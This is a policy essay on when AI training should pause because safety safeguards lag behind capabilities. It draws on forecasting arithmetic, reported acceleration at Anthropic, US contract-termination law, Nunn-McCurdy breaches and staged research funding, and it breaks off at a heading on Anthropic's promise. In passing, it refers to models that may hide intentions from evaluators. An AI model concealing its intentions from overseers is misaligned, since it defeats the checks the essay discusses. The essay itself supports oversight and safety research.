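Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x, and the square root is about 3.6. The tested forecast gives a chance of Φ(−3.1 ÷ 3.6), or about 0.20. The team's forecast accepts the team's own count of its work, which raises the chance to Φ(1.5 ÷ 3.6), or about 0.66.

By the same formula, the original plan would have given the safety work only a 71% chance of finishing first, even if the team had been exactly on schedule for month 12. For a 95% chance, the developer would have needed to expect completion around month 8.

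The formula also gives a rough length for a pause. If the safety work is expected to finish at month 17.1, the developer would have to delay the expected capability date by about three months for an even chance of finishing the safety work first, and by about nine months for a 95% chance. This assumes that the pause stops all progress toward the capability while the safety team keeps working at the same pace. The right probability to aim for depends on how serious the harm could be. A 66% chance might be tolerable for a filter that blocks minor misuse, but hardly for a safeguard against a model that could help someone build a biological weapon.

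The figures depend on assumptions that a developer would have to check. Under a bell curve, finishing three months early is as likely as finishing three months late, which doesn't match the history of late projects. The two dates may not be independent either, since a better coding model could speed up both kinds of work. With a correlation of 0.5, the chance that the safety work finishes first under the tested forecast falls from 0.20 to 0.12, because the two dates tend to move together.

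### When capabilities speed up

The capability forecast may be the less reliable of the two. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR reviewed internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and found that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled compared with March 2024 to October 2025. METR considered the estimate very uncertain and thought the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times.

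Part of the evidence was Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in Anthropic's research, but was unsure of that share.

If the invented developer had based its capability forecast on the old pace, the change would undo its plan. At month 6, the capability was eight months away. Assuming that the faster pace begins then, and keeping the same standard deviations, the odds become:

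| Pace of capability progress from month 6 | Expected capability date | Chance safety is first, tested forecast | Chance safety is first, team's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| As planned | Month 14 | 0.20 | 0.66 |
| 1.3 times | Month 12.2 | 0.09 | 0.46 |
| 2 times | Month 10 | 0.02 | 0.24 |
| 3 times | Month 8.7 | 0.01 | 0.14 |

The safety team's work is the same in each of these rows. Even at the bottom of METR's range, the safety work has a less than even chance of finishing in time under the team's optimistic forecast.

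A six-week pause, the minimum Anthropic announced in November, would help only modestly. If capability progress had doubled, the pause would raise the chance from 0.24 to 0.38 on the team's forecast and from 0.02 to 0.06 on the tested forecast. These figures again assume that the pause stops all capability progress, but WPXI reported a delay only to pretraining.

AI could speed up safety work as well. If it halved the remaining time on both clocks, along with the uncertainty, the odds would stay the same. But METR's estimate is for well-specified tasks, and Infobae reports that METR warned the index covers work that is easy to check and may overstate the real improvement. Much safety work is hard to specify and check, so AI will probably speed it up less. For example, AI might halve the time it takes to write a misuse filter without reducing the time it takes to decide whether a model is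 hiding something.

There are other reasons not to treat METR's doubling as a fixed speed. Growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster by comparison. A benchmark index also doesn't measure any particular dangerous skill. But Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) had found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four public measures by April. Epoch linked that acceleration to reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering.

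Experts did not forecast the acceleration well. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a newsletter post by thezvi, recounts that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors.) The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times during the year. About six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic had put the figure at 1.5 or more. A developer's January forecast of when a capability would arrive could therefore have been badly wrong by autumn, which is a good reason to revise such forecasts whenever the developer tests a new model internally.

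Outsiders are less able to make that revision. METR's estimate included models that Anthropic had not released, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three whose training finished between July and October. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's judgment that Anthropic's public risk report from August "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". A regulator or investor relying on public information would have set the capability date too late.

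METR could not publish most of the evidence it found most useful, because Anthropic redacted it. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but argued that the details could help other developers go faster. He also said many of METR's conclusions matched his own. METR saw no major bottleneck that would prevent more progress over the next 12 months, but it was not confident in that finding.

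### Does alignment research have a reference class?

Some safety work resembles projects that people have finished before. Tightening access controls on a company's computers is an ordinary, if difficult, security project. Developers have also built misuse filters for earlier models. A developer that recorded how long each safeguard took for its last few models, including any later repairs, would have a small set of its own cases to base a forecast on.

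Comparable past work is harder to find for open problems in alignment research, such as detecting hidden intentions. Comparing them with solved scientific problems makes research look faster than it is, because it leaves out the problems that nobody has solved. In 2023, OpenAI set a goal of solving the central problems of aligning very capable AI within four years, but a single target doesn't show how long such work takes.

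The usual formulas assume that work done brings the end closer, which may not be true of research. Suppose each month of work has a 5% chance of producing the needed method. The expected wait is 20 months. After six months without success, the expected wait is still another 20 months, because there was no fixed amount of work for the failed attempts to use up. Measured from the start, the chance of success reaches 51% by month 14 and 95% after almost five years. In practice, nobody knows whether the monthly chance is 5% or close to zero, and a run of failures should lower the estimate of that chance.

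GAO found a milder form of this problem in the airborne laser programme, which it said was in a period of "technology discovery" that no one could force to a schedule. GAO recommended a new estimate with an explicit measure of its uncertainty. An alignment team could do the same, for example by giving a 10% chance of a working method within a year and a 40% chance within five. With a forecast that uncertain, the developer couldn't justify training past a gate by expecting the method to arrive in time. It would have to wait unless it had another safeguard that already worked.

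## When do courts accept that a late project may be terminated?

When a company working for the US government falls behind, the government can sometimes end the contract before the deadline. If the company sues, a judge has to decide whether officials had good enough grounds for expecting it to fail. The judges' test is relevant to safety reviews, because reviewers also have to decide how sure they must be of a missed deadline before they stop a project.

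### Termination for default

The government can end a contract through a *termination for default*, because the contractor has failed to perform, or a *termination for convenience*, because the government no longer wants the work. After a termination for convenience, the contractor can usually recover its costs and some profit. After a termination for default, it may have to return money it has already received and pay the extra cost of hiring a replacement. A contractor that sues therefore usually asks the court to convert the termination for default into one for convenience.

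The rules come from the Federal Acquisition Regulation, which governs US government purchasing. Chief Judge Michel quotes its 1984 clause for fixed-price research contracts in *McDonnell Douglas Corporation and General Dynamics Corporation v. United States* (2009). Under that clause, the government could terminate the contract if the contractor worked in a way that would "endanger performance of this contract", even if the delivery date was still years away. It first had to send a *cure notice* naming the failure and giving the contractor at least ten days to correct it. The government began a broad rewrite of the regulation in 2025, so newer contracts may word this differently.

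### The Lisbon test

In August 1979 the Soil Conservation Service, a federal agency, hired Lisbon Contractors to build a bridge and a concrete flood channel. The deadline was extended to 20 December 1980. According to Judge Nies in *Lisbon Contractors, Inc. v. U.S.* (1987), officials were unhappy with the concrete subcontractor, the site superintendent, the quality of the concrete and the pace of the work.

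At a meeting on 30 April 1980, the two sides argued about how soon Lisbon could remove the forms that held the concrete. The officials left the room for about 20 minutes, and when they returned, the contracting officer announced that Lisbon could not finish satisfactorily on time and that he was terminating the contract. Lisbon's president dropped his demand and offered to finish on time even at a loss, but the officer refused to discuss it.

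The government lost its argument that it only had to prove that Lisbon was behind schedule. The appeals court held that the government must prove that the contracting officer reasonably believed there was "no reasonable likelihood that the contractor could perform the entire contract effort" in the time remaining, a standard lawyers call the Lisbon test. Nobody had formally studied whether Lisbon could finish the remaining work in the nearly eight months it had left, and none of the government's witnesses addressed the question.

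This test is hard to meet. In a later case involving the contractor Alutiiq, on-site government staff believed the project was at least 10% behind schedule, but the Public Contracting Institute reports that the court found this insufficient. Inside Government Contracts adds that disputes and personality conflicts had clouded the government's analysis, and that the court gave little weight to officials' "subjective beliefs" about the contractor.

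The government also lost a case in June 2026 over a roofing contract with Jaxon Construction. Jaxon had missed deadlines and had not begun physical roofing work when the Army sent its cure notice. According to the National Law Review, the appeals board found the Army's concerns legitimate but insufficient to justify the termination. PilieroMazza's *Not So Fast* points out that the decision came from an expedited procedure and sets no precedent. It still shows how far behind a contractor can be without failing the test.

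The hypothetical safety project shows the difference between being behind and being unable to finish on time. At month 6 it was 30% behind on tested points, which gives a forecast finish of month 17.1. With a standard deviation of 3 months, the chance of finishing by month 12 is Φ((12 − 17.1) ÷ 3), or about 4%. The team's own count gives a forecast of month 12.5 and a chance of about 43%. The Lisbon test sets no numerical threshold, but 4% might well count as no reasonable likelihood, and 43% surely would not. The parties would argue in court about whether to count the 13 untested points.

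### The A-12 Avenger

The best-known dispute over the test concerned a far more difficult project, the A-12 Avenger, a stealth aircraft that would fly from carriers. The US Navy hired McDonnell Douglas and General Dynamics to develop it in January 1988. The companies had to build and test eight prototypes and deliver the first in June 1990. They would pay all costs above the contract's ceiling price of about $4.8 billion.

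Two weeks before the first prototype was due, the companies told the Navy that it would be at least a year late and that the cost would far exceed the ceiling. The Navy imposed a new schedule in August 1990 rather than terminate the contract, and made the first prototype due in December 1991. By the end of 1990, the companies were forecasting March 1992.

The trial opinion by Judge Hodges (2007), in *McDonnell Douglas Corporation and General Dynamics Corporation v. United States of America*, shows that the project looked further along on paper than in the factory. The Navy had made 433 requests for action during its final design review, and an admiral had signed off every one by late October 1990, so by that count the review was 100% complete. But General Dynamics was struggling to make the large composite parts that the design required. In December, one of its managers warned colleagues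 to assume that they had no usable copy of one part for any of the first three aircraft.

In March 1990, status reports showed a first flight in December 1990, but A. L. Briggs, a McDonnell Douglas vice president, looked at the shop floor and expected it at least four to six months later. That December, he was about 50% confident in the March 1992 date, and thought even that would require significant changes.

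Defense Secretary Dick Cheney praised the programme to Congress in April 1990 and learned of its problems weeks later. On 14 December he ordered the Navy to show why he should not cancel it. Three days later the Navy sent the companies a cure notice with a deadline of 2 January. Hodges concluded that the government had, for practical purposes, already decided to terminate.

The companies replied that they could not meet the schedule. They offered to absorb a $1.5 billion loss if the Navy would replace the fixed-price contract with one that reimbursed their costs. At a meeting about the notice, General Dynamics' chief executive told officials that "Mother Nature won't allow correction of all defects". The Navy terminated the contract on 7 January 1991 and later demanded the return of about $1.35 billion.

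If the termination was for default, the companies would have to repay more than $1 billion instead of recovering almost $4 billion in unpaid costs, according to Route Fifty's *Federal Contract Law* (2003). By 2009 the government was also seeking about $1.4 billion in interest, the Daily Herald reported in *Boeing, General Dynamics Lose appeal of canceled A-12 contract*.

| Year | Court | What it did |
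|---|---|---|
| 1996 | Court of Federal Claims | Rejected the default termination because Cheney had effectively forced the Navy's hand |
| 1999 | Federal Circuit | Reversed that ruling because the termination was related to the companies' performance |
| 2001 | Court of Federal Claims | Upheld the termination solely because the companies would miss the December 1991 date |
| 2003 | Federal Circuit | Sent the case back because the trial court had misapplied the Lisbon test |
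| 2007 | Court of Federal Claims | Upheld the termination on the evidence as a whole |
| 2009 | Federal Circuit | Agreed with the 2007 ruling |
| 2011 | Supreme Court | Set aside the 2009 judgment because of a dispute over secret evidence |

The Supreme Court case concerned the companies' defence that the government had withheld what it had learned about stealth technology from earlier aircraft. No court could try that defence fully without exposing military secrets. After the 2009 decision, General Dynamics and Boeing, which had taken over McDonnell Douglas, petitioned the Supreme Court, and the government opposed them in the Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States in Opposition*. The Court ruled that if secrecy prevented a fair trial of a plausible defence, neither side could use the courts to collect from the other. In 2014 the companies settled by giving the Navy aircraft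 and credits worth about $400 million.

The Supreme Court did not change the Lisbon test, but it did set aside the 2009 judgment. Michel's opinion is therefore no longer binding precedent, though its reasoning is still useful.

### What judges look at

The 2003 appeal opinion, by Judge Clevenger in *McDonnell Douglas Corporation and General Dynamics Corporation v. United States* (2003), held that a contractor need not have abandoned the work before the government can terminate. Worry about one milestone isn't enough either. It also listed factors that courts usually consider, which have rough equivalents in safety work:

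| Factor | Evidence in the A-12 or Lisbon case | Possible equivalent in safety work |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage complete compared with time remaining | The A-12 contract had no usable completion date to compare with | Tested points compared with the time before the next training stage |
| Missed progress milestones | The A-12's first flight slipped from June 1990 to March 1992 or later | Repeated failures of the same outside test |
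| Problems with subcontractors and suppliers | Lisbon's concrete subcontractor performed poorly | An outside tester is months behind |
| Financial situation | The A-12 companies were spending $120–150 million of their own money a month | Managers move safety staff or computers to capability work |
| Past performance | The A-12 companies had also missed the original schedule | Safeguards for the last two models were late |

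Finances matter because they affect the work. A Pentagon procurement official testified that a contractor short of money can't afford to try another approach when the first one fails. The A-12 companies removed 110 people from the programme around the time they missed the first flight date. An alignment team that loses researchers or computing time is similarly limited in what it can try, even if the company has plenty of money.

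The evidence has to concern the contractor's position when the government terminated the contract, but the contracting officer need not have read all of it. Hodges thought the court could consider Briggs's reports even if the officer did not know about them, as long as the government had access to the information.

The A-12 case is hard to reconcile with Lisbon. In both, the contracting officer failed to work out whether the contractor could finish in the time left, yet the government lost Lisbon and won the 2009 appeal in the A-12 case. Michel explained that the review is objective, so a court can uphold a termination if the facts justified it, even if the officer's analysis was incomplete. The A-12 record included the companies' own statements that they could not meet the schedule or the price, whereas Lisbon's president had offered to finish on time.

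### A contract with no end date

The Navy's new schedule postponed the prototypes but not the first production aircraft, which was still due in June 1991, six months before the first prototype. Michel agreed with Hodges that enforcing both sets of dates would be "nonsensical", so the contract had no definite completion date.

The A-12 companies argued that without a completion date nobody could say they would miss it, so the government could never terminate for lack of progress. Michel rejected this, relying on an older case about a company that had stopped making mail trucks. The court in that case had treated the cure notice as a substitute for a schedule. Once the government sends the notice, the contractor has to explain how it will finish. The companies offered no evidence that they could have finished the A-12 by any date unless the Navy changed the contract.

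The contractors had a good reply to the comparison: they were still building aircraft and spending heavily, while the truck company had laid off most of its workers and was producing nothing. Michel accepted the difference but gave more weight to the contractors' condition that they would continue only with a new contract.

The companies also warned that the ruling would let the government terminate over any small slip. Michel answered that first flight was one of the most important milestones in the contract, and he called termination without a completion date "the exception, not the norm". The Navy had extended the deadline for first flight from 30 months to 48, and the companies still expected to miss it. They estimated that they would finish testing two years and three months late.

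### What carries over to AI

None of these cases involved AI, and the Lisbon test applies to government contracts. A company training a model with its own money has usually not promised anyone to finish its safety work by a certain date. The test is still a useful model for a halting rule, though some parts fit better than others.

The rule about evidence applies well to AI projects. A reckless decision to pass a gate may look sound if the outcome is lucky, so a developer could keep a fixed record of each decision, including the test results, the forecast and any objections from staff. A later reviewer could then judge the decision by what the developer could have known at the time.

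An AI project also needs a consistent schedule. If a developer moves its security milestone from October to January but leaves the start of pretraining in November, its plan has the same flaw as the Navy's. The developer can avoid this problem by tying the milestone to the start of pretraining, whenever that is.

Judging delay by the whole of the work is a poor fit for AI safety milestones. A contractor that is late with one part can often catch up elsewhere, and the customer may lose little if the finished product arrives on time. But a thief could take a model's weights while the security team was catching up, so one missing safeguard may be a good reason to halt even when the whole programme is likely to finish on schedule.

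### Who has to prove the case?

The largest difference is the burden of proof. Under the Lisbon test, the party that wants to stop the work must justify stopping, so the contractor wins if the evidence is inconclusive. Under a safety rule with the opposite burden, the developer would have to show that it was ready to continue, and the work would stop if the evidence were inconclusive.

The tested forecast gave the invented project's safety work a 20% chance of finishing before the dangerous capability arrived, and the team's forecast gave it a 66% chance. On either figure, training would probably continue if someone had to prove that there was no reasonable likelihood of finishing in time, but it would stop if the developer had to show that the safeguard would very probably be ready.

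The right burden depends on which mistake is worse. Let *q* be the chance that the safeguard will be late, *H* the expected harm from continuing when it is late, and *D* the cost of halting when it would have been on time. Halting has the lower expected cost when:

*q* > *D* ÷ (*D* + *H*)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the developer should halt when the safeguard is more likely than not to be late. On the team's optimistic forecast, *q* is 0.34, so halting is better if *H* is more than about twice *D*. If "no reasonable likelihood" meant a chance of success below 5%, this formula would justify the Lisbon test only if a wrongful termination were about 19 times as bad as a wrongful continuation.

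That might be defensible in contract law. Michel described the interests at stake as the contractor's in holding the government to its bargain and the government's in not wasting taxpayers' money. A wrongful termination for default can do great damage to one company, while letting a late project run a few more months mostly costs money. With a dangerous model, much of the harm from continuing could fall on people who have no contract with the developer and no say in the decision. This is the strongest reason to reverse the burden, at least for severe risks.

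Reversing the burden of proof has drawbacks too. Nobody can prove that a model is completely safe, so an official who disliked a company could keep asking for more evidence. A large developer could also afford to produce that evidence more easily than a small one. Setting the acceptance tests before the work starts limits both problems, because the developer then has to pass known tests rather than meet open-ended demands. For a minor risk, such as a filter that lets through some spam, the burden may reasonably stay on whoever wants to stop the project.

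Cohen Seglias' *Termination for Default* cites earlier rulings that treat a default termination as a "drastic action" requiring solid evidence. A two-week pause in a training run is far less drastic, since the developer keeps the model and can resume. It makes sense to require less evidence for a pause than for ending a project, even if the burden of proof falls on the same party as in contract law.

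A cure notice could combine the two burdens. A board or regulator would first have to identify a specific problem, such as a failed test of weight security. The developer would then have a fixed time to show how it would correct the problem, and the halt would follow if it couldn't. Contractors normally keep working during the ten-day notice period, but a developer facing a severe risk would need to stop the affected work as soon as it received the notice, because the model might otherwise gain the dangerous ability during that time.

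The developer holds much of the evidence about a model, and some of it is too sensitive to publish. In the A-12 case, secrecy led the Supreme Court to leave both sides where they were. If a regulator had to prove its case and the developer could withhold the evidence, the same approach would let training continue. If the developer bore the burden of proof, it could not pass the gate until it showed the evidence to an assessor bound by confidentiality.

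## How do funders stop projects that miss their milestones?

An official who ends a late contract for default has to justify stopping. For the Pentagon's largest weapons programmes, the Nunn-McCurdy law reverses that burden and comes close to an automatic halt. Once costs have risen far enough, the defence secretary must end the programme unless he or she certifies in writing that it should continue. Research funders usually take a simpler approach, paying for one phase at a time and deciding afterwards whether to pay for the next.

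### What counts as a breach

A rise in a programme's cost per unit triggers the Nunn-McCurdy Act. The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Cost Overruns and The Nunn-McCurdy Act* (2025) describes two levels of breach, each measured against both the programme's current and original baselines, which are the approved estimates the Pentagon compares later costs with.

| Breach | Rise over current baseline | Rise over original baseline | Consequence |
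|---|---|---|---|
| Significant | 15% | 30% | Report to Congress |
| Critical | 25% | 50% | Termination unless the secretary certifies the programme |

Schwartz (2011), in *The Nunn-McCurdy Act*, explains that Congress added the original-baseline test so that the Pentagon could not avoid a breach by resetting the baseline. Suppose a missile's original baseline is $100 million per unit. The cost rises to $124 million, the Pentagon adopts that figure as the new baseline, and the cost then rises to $150 million. That is only 21% above the current baseline, but it is 50% above the original and therefore a critical breach. A rule for safety milestones could measure delay from the first agreed date for the same reason.

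Cost per unit can mislead because it includes a share of the development cost. If a programme spends $10 billion on development and buys 100 aircraft at $100 million each, the average cost is $200 million. Cutting the order to 60 raises the average to $267 million, a critical breach, even though nothing has become more expensive. The Congressional Research Service found that smaller orders had directly caused some breaches. Similarly, if a developer removes ten finished points from its safety plan, the percentage complete falls even though no safeguard has become weaker.

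A late programme that stays within its cost limits doesn't breach the law. A delay of six months or more in a major milestone only requires an extra report to Congress.

### The certifications that save a programme

After a critical breach, the defence secretary has to find the cause and work out what finishing the programme would cost. Under the U.S. Code, the secretary then has 60 days from the due date of a cost report to certify that:

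- the programme is essential to national security;
- no cheaper alternative would provide acceptable capability;
- the Pentagon's cost-analysis office has found the new unit-cost estimates reasonable;
- the programme matters more than those that will lose money to pay for it;
- its managers can control its costs.

PolicyRisk's *Breach of Critical Cost Growth Threshold* shows that Congress kept all five certification requirements when it changed some of the surrounding wording in December 2025. Without the certification, the Pentagon may not commit money to the programme's major contracts.

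The third certification resembles GAO's check on whether a contractor's completion estimate fits its record. It concerns only the new estimate, so a programme that has doubled in price can pass if the higher price is believable. The other certifications are meant to show whether the programme is worth that price. The criterion "essential to national security" has no numerical threshold, and the official who judges it works for the department that wants the weapon.

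If a programme is allowed to continue, the secretary must withdraw its most recent milestone approval and restructure it to address the cause of the breach. Managers then need a new approval before they sign new contracts or expand existing ones, although the responsible official can allow exceptions to avoid wasting resources.

### The Sentinel missile

Sentinel is the planned replacement for the Minuteman III, a nuclear missile the United States has deployed since 1970. On 18 January 2024, the Air Force told Congress that Sentinel was in critical breach. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) reports that the estimated cost per missile had risen 37%, from $118 million to at least $162 million.

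William LaPlante, the Pentagon's acquisition chief, certified the Sentinel missile programme in July 2024 and withdrew its Milestone B approval, which had allowed full engineering development to begin. The Department of Defense put the total cost at $140.9 billion, 81% more than in September 2020. Military Times' *US Air Force sees early 2030s rollout for revamped Sentinel nuclear missile* (2026) gives the original cost and schedule.

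| | Original plan | July 2024 review | Reported in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | $77.7 billion | $140.9 billion | New estimate not ready in September |
| Initial capability | 2029 | Delay of several years | Early 2030s |
| Milestone B | Approved in 2020 | Withdrawn | New decision planned by year-end |
| Silos | Convert existing silos | Restructure the programme | Build new silos |

Work on Sentinel continued after the breach. The U.S. Air Force's *Delivering deterrence* (2026) states that the service and its contractors kept doing critical technical work throughout the restructuring. The Pentagon requested $4.6 billion for the program for fiscal year 2027. In February 2026, GAO's *National Security Snapshot* (2026) gave March 2028 as the date of the first flight, about four years later than first planned. In December, the contractor Northrop Grumman said that the Air Force had approved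 flight tests starting in 2027, according to Interfax's *ВВС США утвердило намеченное на 2027 год первое летное испытание МБР Sentinel*.

But a rule that only forces a redesign can still be useful. The review led the Air Force to abandon its plan to reuse the old silos. The Vanguard USA's *Sentinel ICBM review reopens as Air Force turns to new silos* quotes an official notice from October 2026 that calls the earlier approach "unachievable". GAO described the breach as a chance to correct fundamental problems with the programme, including its design tools and the design of its launch sites.

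The certification of the cost estimate was less reassuring. The Pentagon's cost office is separate from the Air Force, but it had produced the $140.9 billion figure itself, so it was judging its own work when it found the new estimates reasonable. By February 2026, GAO considered the true cost uncertain. Software development was still slow, and the Air Force and its contractor had not settled the software design. Aviation Week's *USAF Sentinel Design Matures And Tests Continue Ahead Of Key Decision* reported that new cost figures were still not ready.

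The Pentagon had a serious reason to continue. GAO warned that Sentinel's delays might require the Air Force to operate the Minuteman III until 2050, 14 years longer than planned. LaPlante said officials had weighed the cost against the risk of not modernising the nuclear force. His decision may have been right, but it shows why a presumption of termination is weakest for projects a government thinks it can't do without. A government that saw a frontier model as essential to competing with a rival country could use the same argument to keep training it.

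### How often a breach ends a programme

The Pentagon counted 24 cost breaches in the ten years from 2012, half of them critical. It has rarely cancelled a programme over a breach, though it did cancel the Navy Area missile defence system in 2001 and the Armed Reconnaissance Helicopter in 2008.

Counting cancellations could understate the law's effect, because managers may control costs more carefully to avoid a breach. Congress enacted the current presumption of termination in 2009. Breaches averaged about 5.7 a year in the 13 years from 1997 and 2.4 a year in the later ten-year period. The tougher law may have contributed to the fall, but the number and type of programmes also changed, so these averages don't isolate its effect.

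*Amend the Nunn McCurdy Act to Improve Congressional Oversight*, an advocacy fact sheet, objects that the law is reactive and that the secretary can reinstate programmes despite huge overruns. Some analysts also think the process is too slow, according to a Congressional Research Service passage quoted by Inside Defense. They argue that more than 300 days can sometimes pass between when a manager first has good reason to suspect a critical breach and the certification. A delay that long would be a serious problem for AI. In the invented safety project, a manager who spotted trouble at month 6 would get a decision around month 16, two months after the dangerous capability was expected to arrive.

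Checking that a project is ready before approving it might prevent more trouble than acting once it breaches a limit. The Congressional Research Service cites a 2017 study by the research organisation RAND, which found that Air Force programmes with extreme cost growth had typically received Milestone B approval too early. By the time such a programme breaches its cost limit, the government has usually spent years on work based on that premature approval.

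### A trigger based on time

Congress once had separate rules for the Pentagon's large computer systems, which counted a delay of a year or more to a major scheduled event as a critical change. Failure to reach a full deployment decision within five years, a large rise in cost, or a serious loss of expected performance also counted. Officials then had to re-examine the programme and certify it to Congress, much as they do under Nunn-McCurdy. Congress repealed the rules in its defence act for the 2017 fiscal year.

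The one-year limit depended on the original schedule, so a manager could make a breach less likely by promising a late date at the start. The five-year limit was harder to avoid, but a well-run system that needed six years from the beginning could breach it. A safety rule could use both kinds of limit. For example, it might require a review if a safeguard slips by three months, and a halt if the safeguard isn't ready when the model reaches a stated capability, regardless of the schedule.

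### Paying for one phase at a time

A funder can end a staged grant without legislation. It pays for a first phase, holds a *go/no-go review*, and pays for the next phase only if the decision is "go". If the funder takes no action, funding ends when the money for the current phase runs out.

A made-up example shows why funders like this arrangement. A project costs £20 million, has a 30% chance of working and would be worth £50 million if it did. Paying for everything at once has an expected value of 0.3 × 50 − 20, a loss of £5 million. Now suppose that a £2 million first phase would reveal whether the project can work. The funder would spend the remaining £18 million only on a project that passed:

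Expected value = −2 + 0.3 × (50 − 18) = £7.6 million

The gain depends on how willing the reviewers are to reject projects. If they also approve 40% of the projects that can't work, the expected value falls to about £2.6 million. If they approve every project, the funder again loses £5 million.

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has long built milestone tests into its programmes. It asks people proposing programmes what the "mid-term and final 'exams'" will be, as part of a list of questions named after its former director George Heilmeier. In its solicitations, DARPA commonly divides a programme into phases with measurable targets, and it treats the later phases as options that it can decline to fund.

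DARPA's Quantum Benchmarking Initiative, which examines whether anyone can build a useful quantum computer by 2033, supports companies in stages. A company must describe a plausible machine and then defend its research plan before a government-led team tests its hardware. A company that doesn't advance loses DARPA's support but can continue with its investors' money. An AI developer with other funding could also continue after losing one funder's support.

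### ARIA and Safeguarded AI

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government research funder, ran its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme in phases. The goal, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, was to show that frontier AI techniques can produce systems with verifiable safety guarantees. The programme had three technical areas: the underlying tools, the machine learning needed to use them, and practical applications such as energy networks.

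For the second area, ARIA planned to spend £1 million on up to five teams, which would have three and a half months to write full proposals. It would then give one non-profit £18 million to do the work. The ARIA (2025) call for the larger grant, with a deadline of 1 October 2025, was also open to teams that had not received first-phase money, so it was a new competition rather than a review of whether the first teams had met their milestones.

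ARIA never awarded the £18 million. In an interview dated 28 November 2025, ARIA (2025) explained that its staff had come to think they would probably select no team. They now expected ordinary frontier models to soon have, "by default", many of the machine learning capabilities that the winner would have developed. They based this on the trend across the last four or five such models and cited METR's data on the length of tasks that AI systems could complete. The programme's leader said it had not occurred to him that ARIA could abandon the selection so close to the deadline until its chief technology officer suggested stopping it immediately.

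Stopping a project is easier between phases, before the funder has promised the larger sum. ARIA had planned to spend only about a twentieth of the second area's £19 million before choosing a winner. It had no main contract to terminate and did not have to prove that anyone had failed.

The programme itself continued. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* later reported that the programme was expanding its work on tools under a new director and shifting its applications work, probably towards cybersecurity and microelectronics first.

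ARIA stopped part of a safety programme because rapid progress in AI had made the planned work seem less valuable, not because the programme had missed a safety milestone. Stopping may have been a sensible use of public money, since there is little point in spending £18 million to develop something that will soon be available anyway. But that depends on whether the new capabilities arrive in a form that the safety researchers can use, and whether someone still builds and tests the safeguards.

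The decision also shows that a funder can stop only the work it pays for. ARIA could stop its own project, but it could not slow the frontier models whose progress changed its plan, because it was not funding them. If a team funded to build a safeguard fell behind, a no-go decision would end the safety work while the models it was meant to protect against continued to improve. A funder that still needed the safeguard would do better to give the money to another team.

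### Investors in AI companies

Investors can make their money conditional too. In March 2025 the Japanese investment group SoftBank agreed to invest up to $40 billion in OpenAI, but the total could fall to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year. That September the chipmaker Nvidia announced plans to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI in stages as OpenAI brought new computing capacity into use.

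Neither condition, as announced, concerned safety. Nvidia's plan would have rewarded OpenAI for adding computing power, which could bring a dangerous capability sooner. But both deals show that investors in AI companies can make billions of dollars conditional on a specific event. A contract could require that an outside tester has failed to copy the model's weights as easily as that a gigawatt of capacity is in use, although agreeing on the test would take more work.

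Philanthropic funders have sometimes sought influence through a seat on the grantee's board. In 2017, Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, awarded OpenAI $30 million over three years for general support, and one of its leaders joined OpenAI's board. A board member can respond to problems that nobody foresaw when the grant was written, but has only one vote among several.

Even if the agreement lets a funder withhold an instalment, doing so may not stop training. Suppose a developer has $12 billion in cash, spends $2 billion a month more than it earns, and misses a safety milestone that would have released another $3 billion. It can still operate for six months, instead of seven and a half. During that time it can look for another investor or cut costs, possibly by shrinking the safety team that is behind schedule.

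If a funder restricted an instalment to safety work, the developer could spend the new money on safety and move its existing cash to training. A supplier of computing power has more direct control, since a training run can't continue without computers. But cutting off all computing power would also stop the safety tests, so the supplier would need to see which jobs the developer was running.

### What each arrangement would stop

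The table compares the three kinds of funding by what would happen if a safety milestone were missed.

| Arrangement | Who measures | What happens by default | Effect of a missed safety milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presumption of termination, as in Nunn-McCurdy | The military service reports costs, and the Pentagon's cost office judges the new estimate | The programme ends unless the secretary certifies it | None under the present law, which measures cost; a safety version could stop the whole project |
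| Staged grant | The funder's reviewers, sometimes with outside testers | Funding ends with the current phase | Ends the grant, but not capability work paid for by others |
| Investor's instalments | Whoever the contract names | Depends on the contract | Delays or reduces the money, while the developer can continue with other funds |

Of these, only a presumption of termination puts the whole project at risk by default. Copying it directly would be a mistake, because ending a project would also end its overdue safety work. It would make more sense to apply the presumption to the next stage of training, which would not begin unless someone certified that the safeguard had passed its test. The certifier should not be the person who wants the training to start.

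An investor could try to make stopping the default through a contract in which the developer promises not to begin a particular training run until a named tester has accepted the required safeguard. The promise would cover all of the developer's computers and money. The investor would need a right to inspect the training schedule, or it might not learn of a breach until the model existed. Even with that right, it might recover money after a breach but could not undo the training. An investor whose return depended on the next model would also be tempted to waive the promise.

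## What have AI developers promised to do if safeguards are not ready?

A developer can stop all of its own AI work, not just the part that a particular funder pays for. Most large AI developers have published policies on when they would do so, usually as *if-then commitments*. The developer promises that if a model reaches a stated level of dangerous ability, it will have certain safeguards in place, and that it will hold back training or release until those safeguards are ready.

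METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) helped define a policy in which a developer states how capable a model it can handle with its current protections, and under what conditions it would be too dangerous to continue until those protections improve. The policy has no calendar date and applies whenever a dangerous ability arrives before the safeguard is ready. METR thought widespread adoption would significantly reduce the risk of catastrophe, but it expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient.

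### Anthropic's original promise

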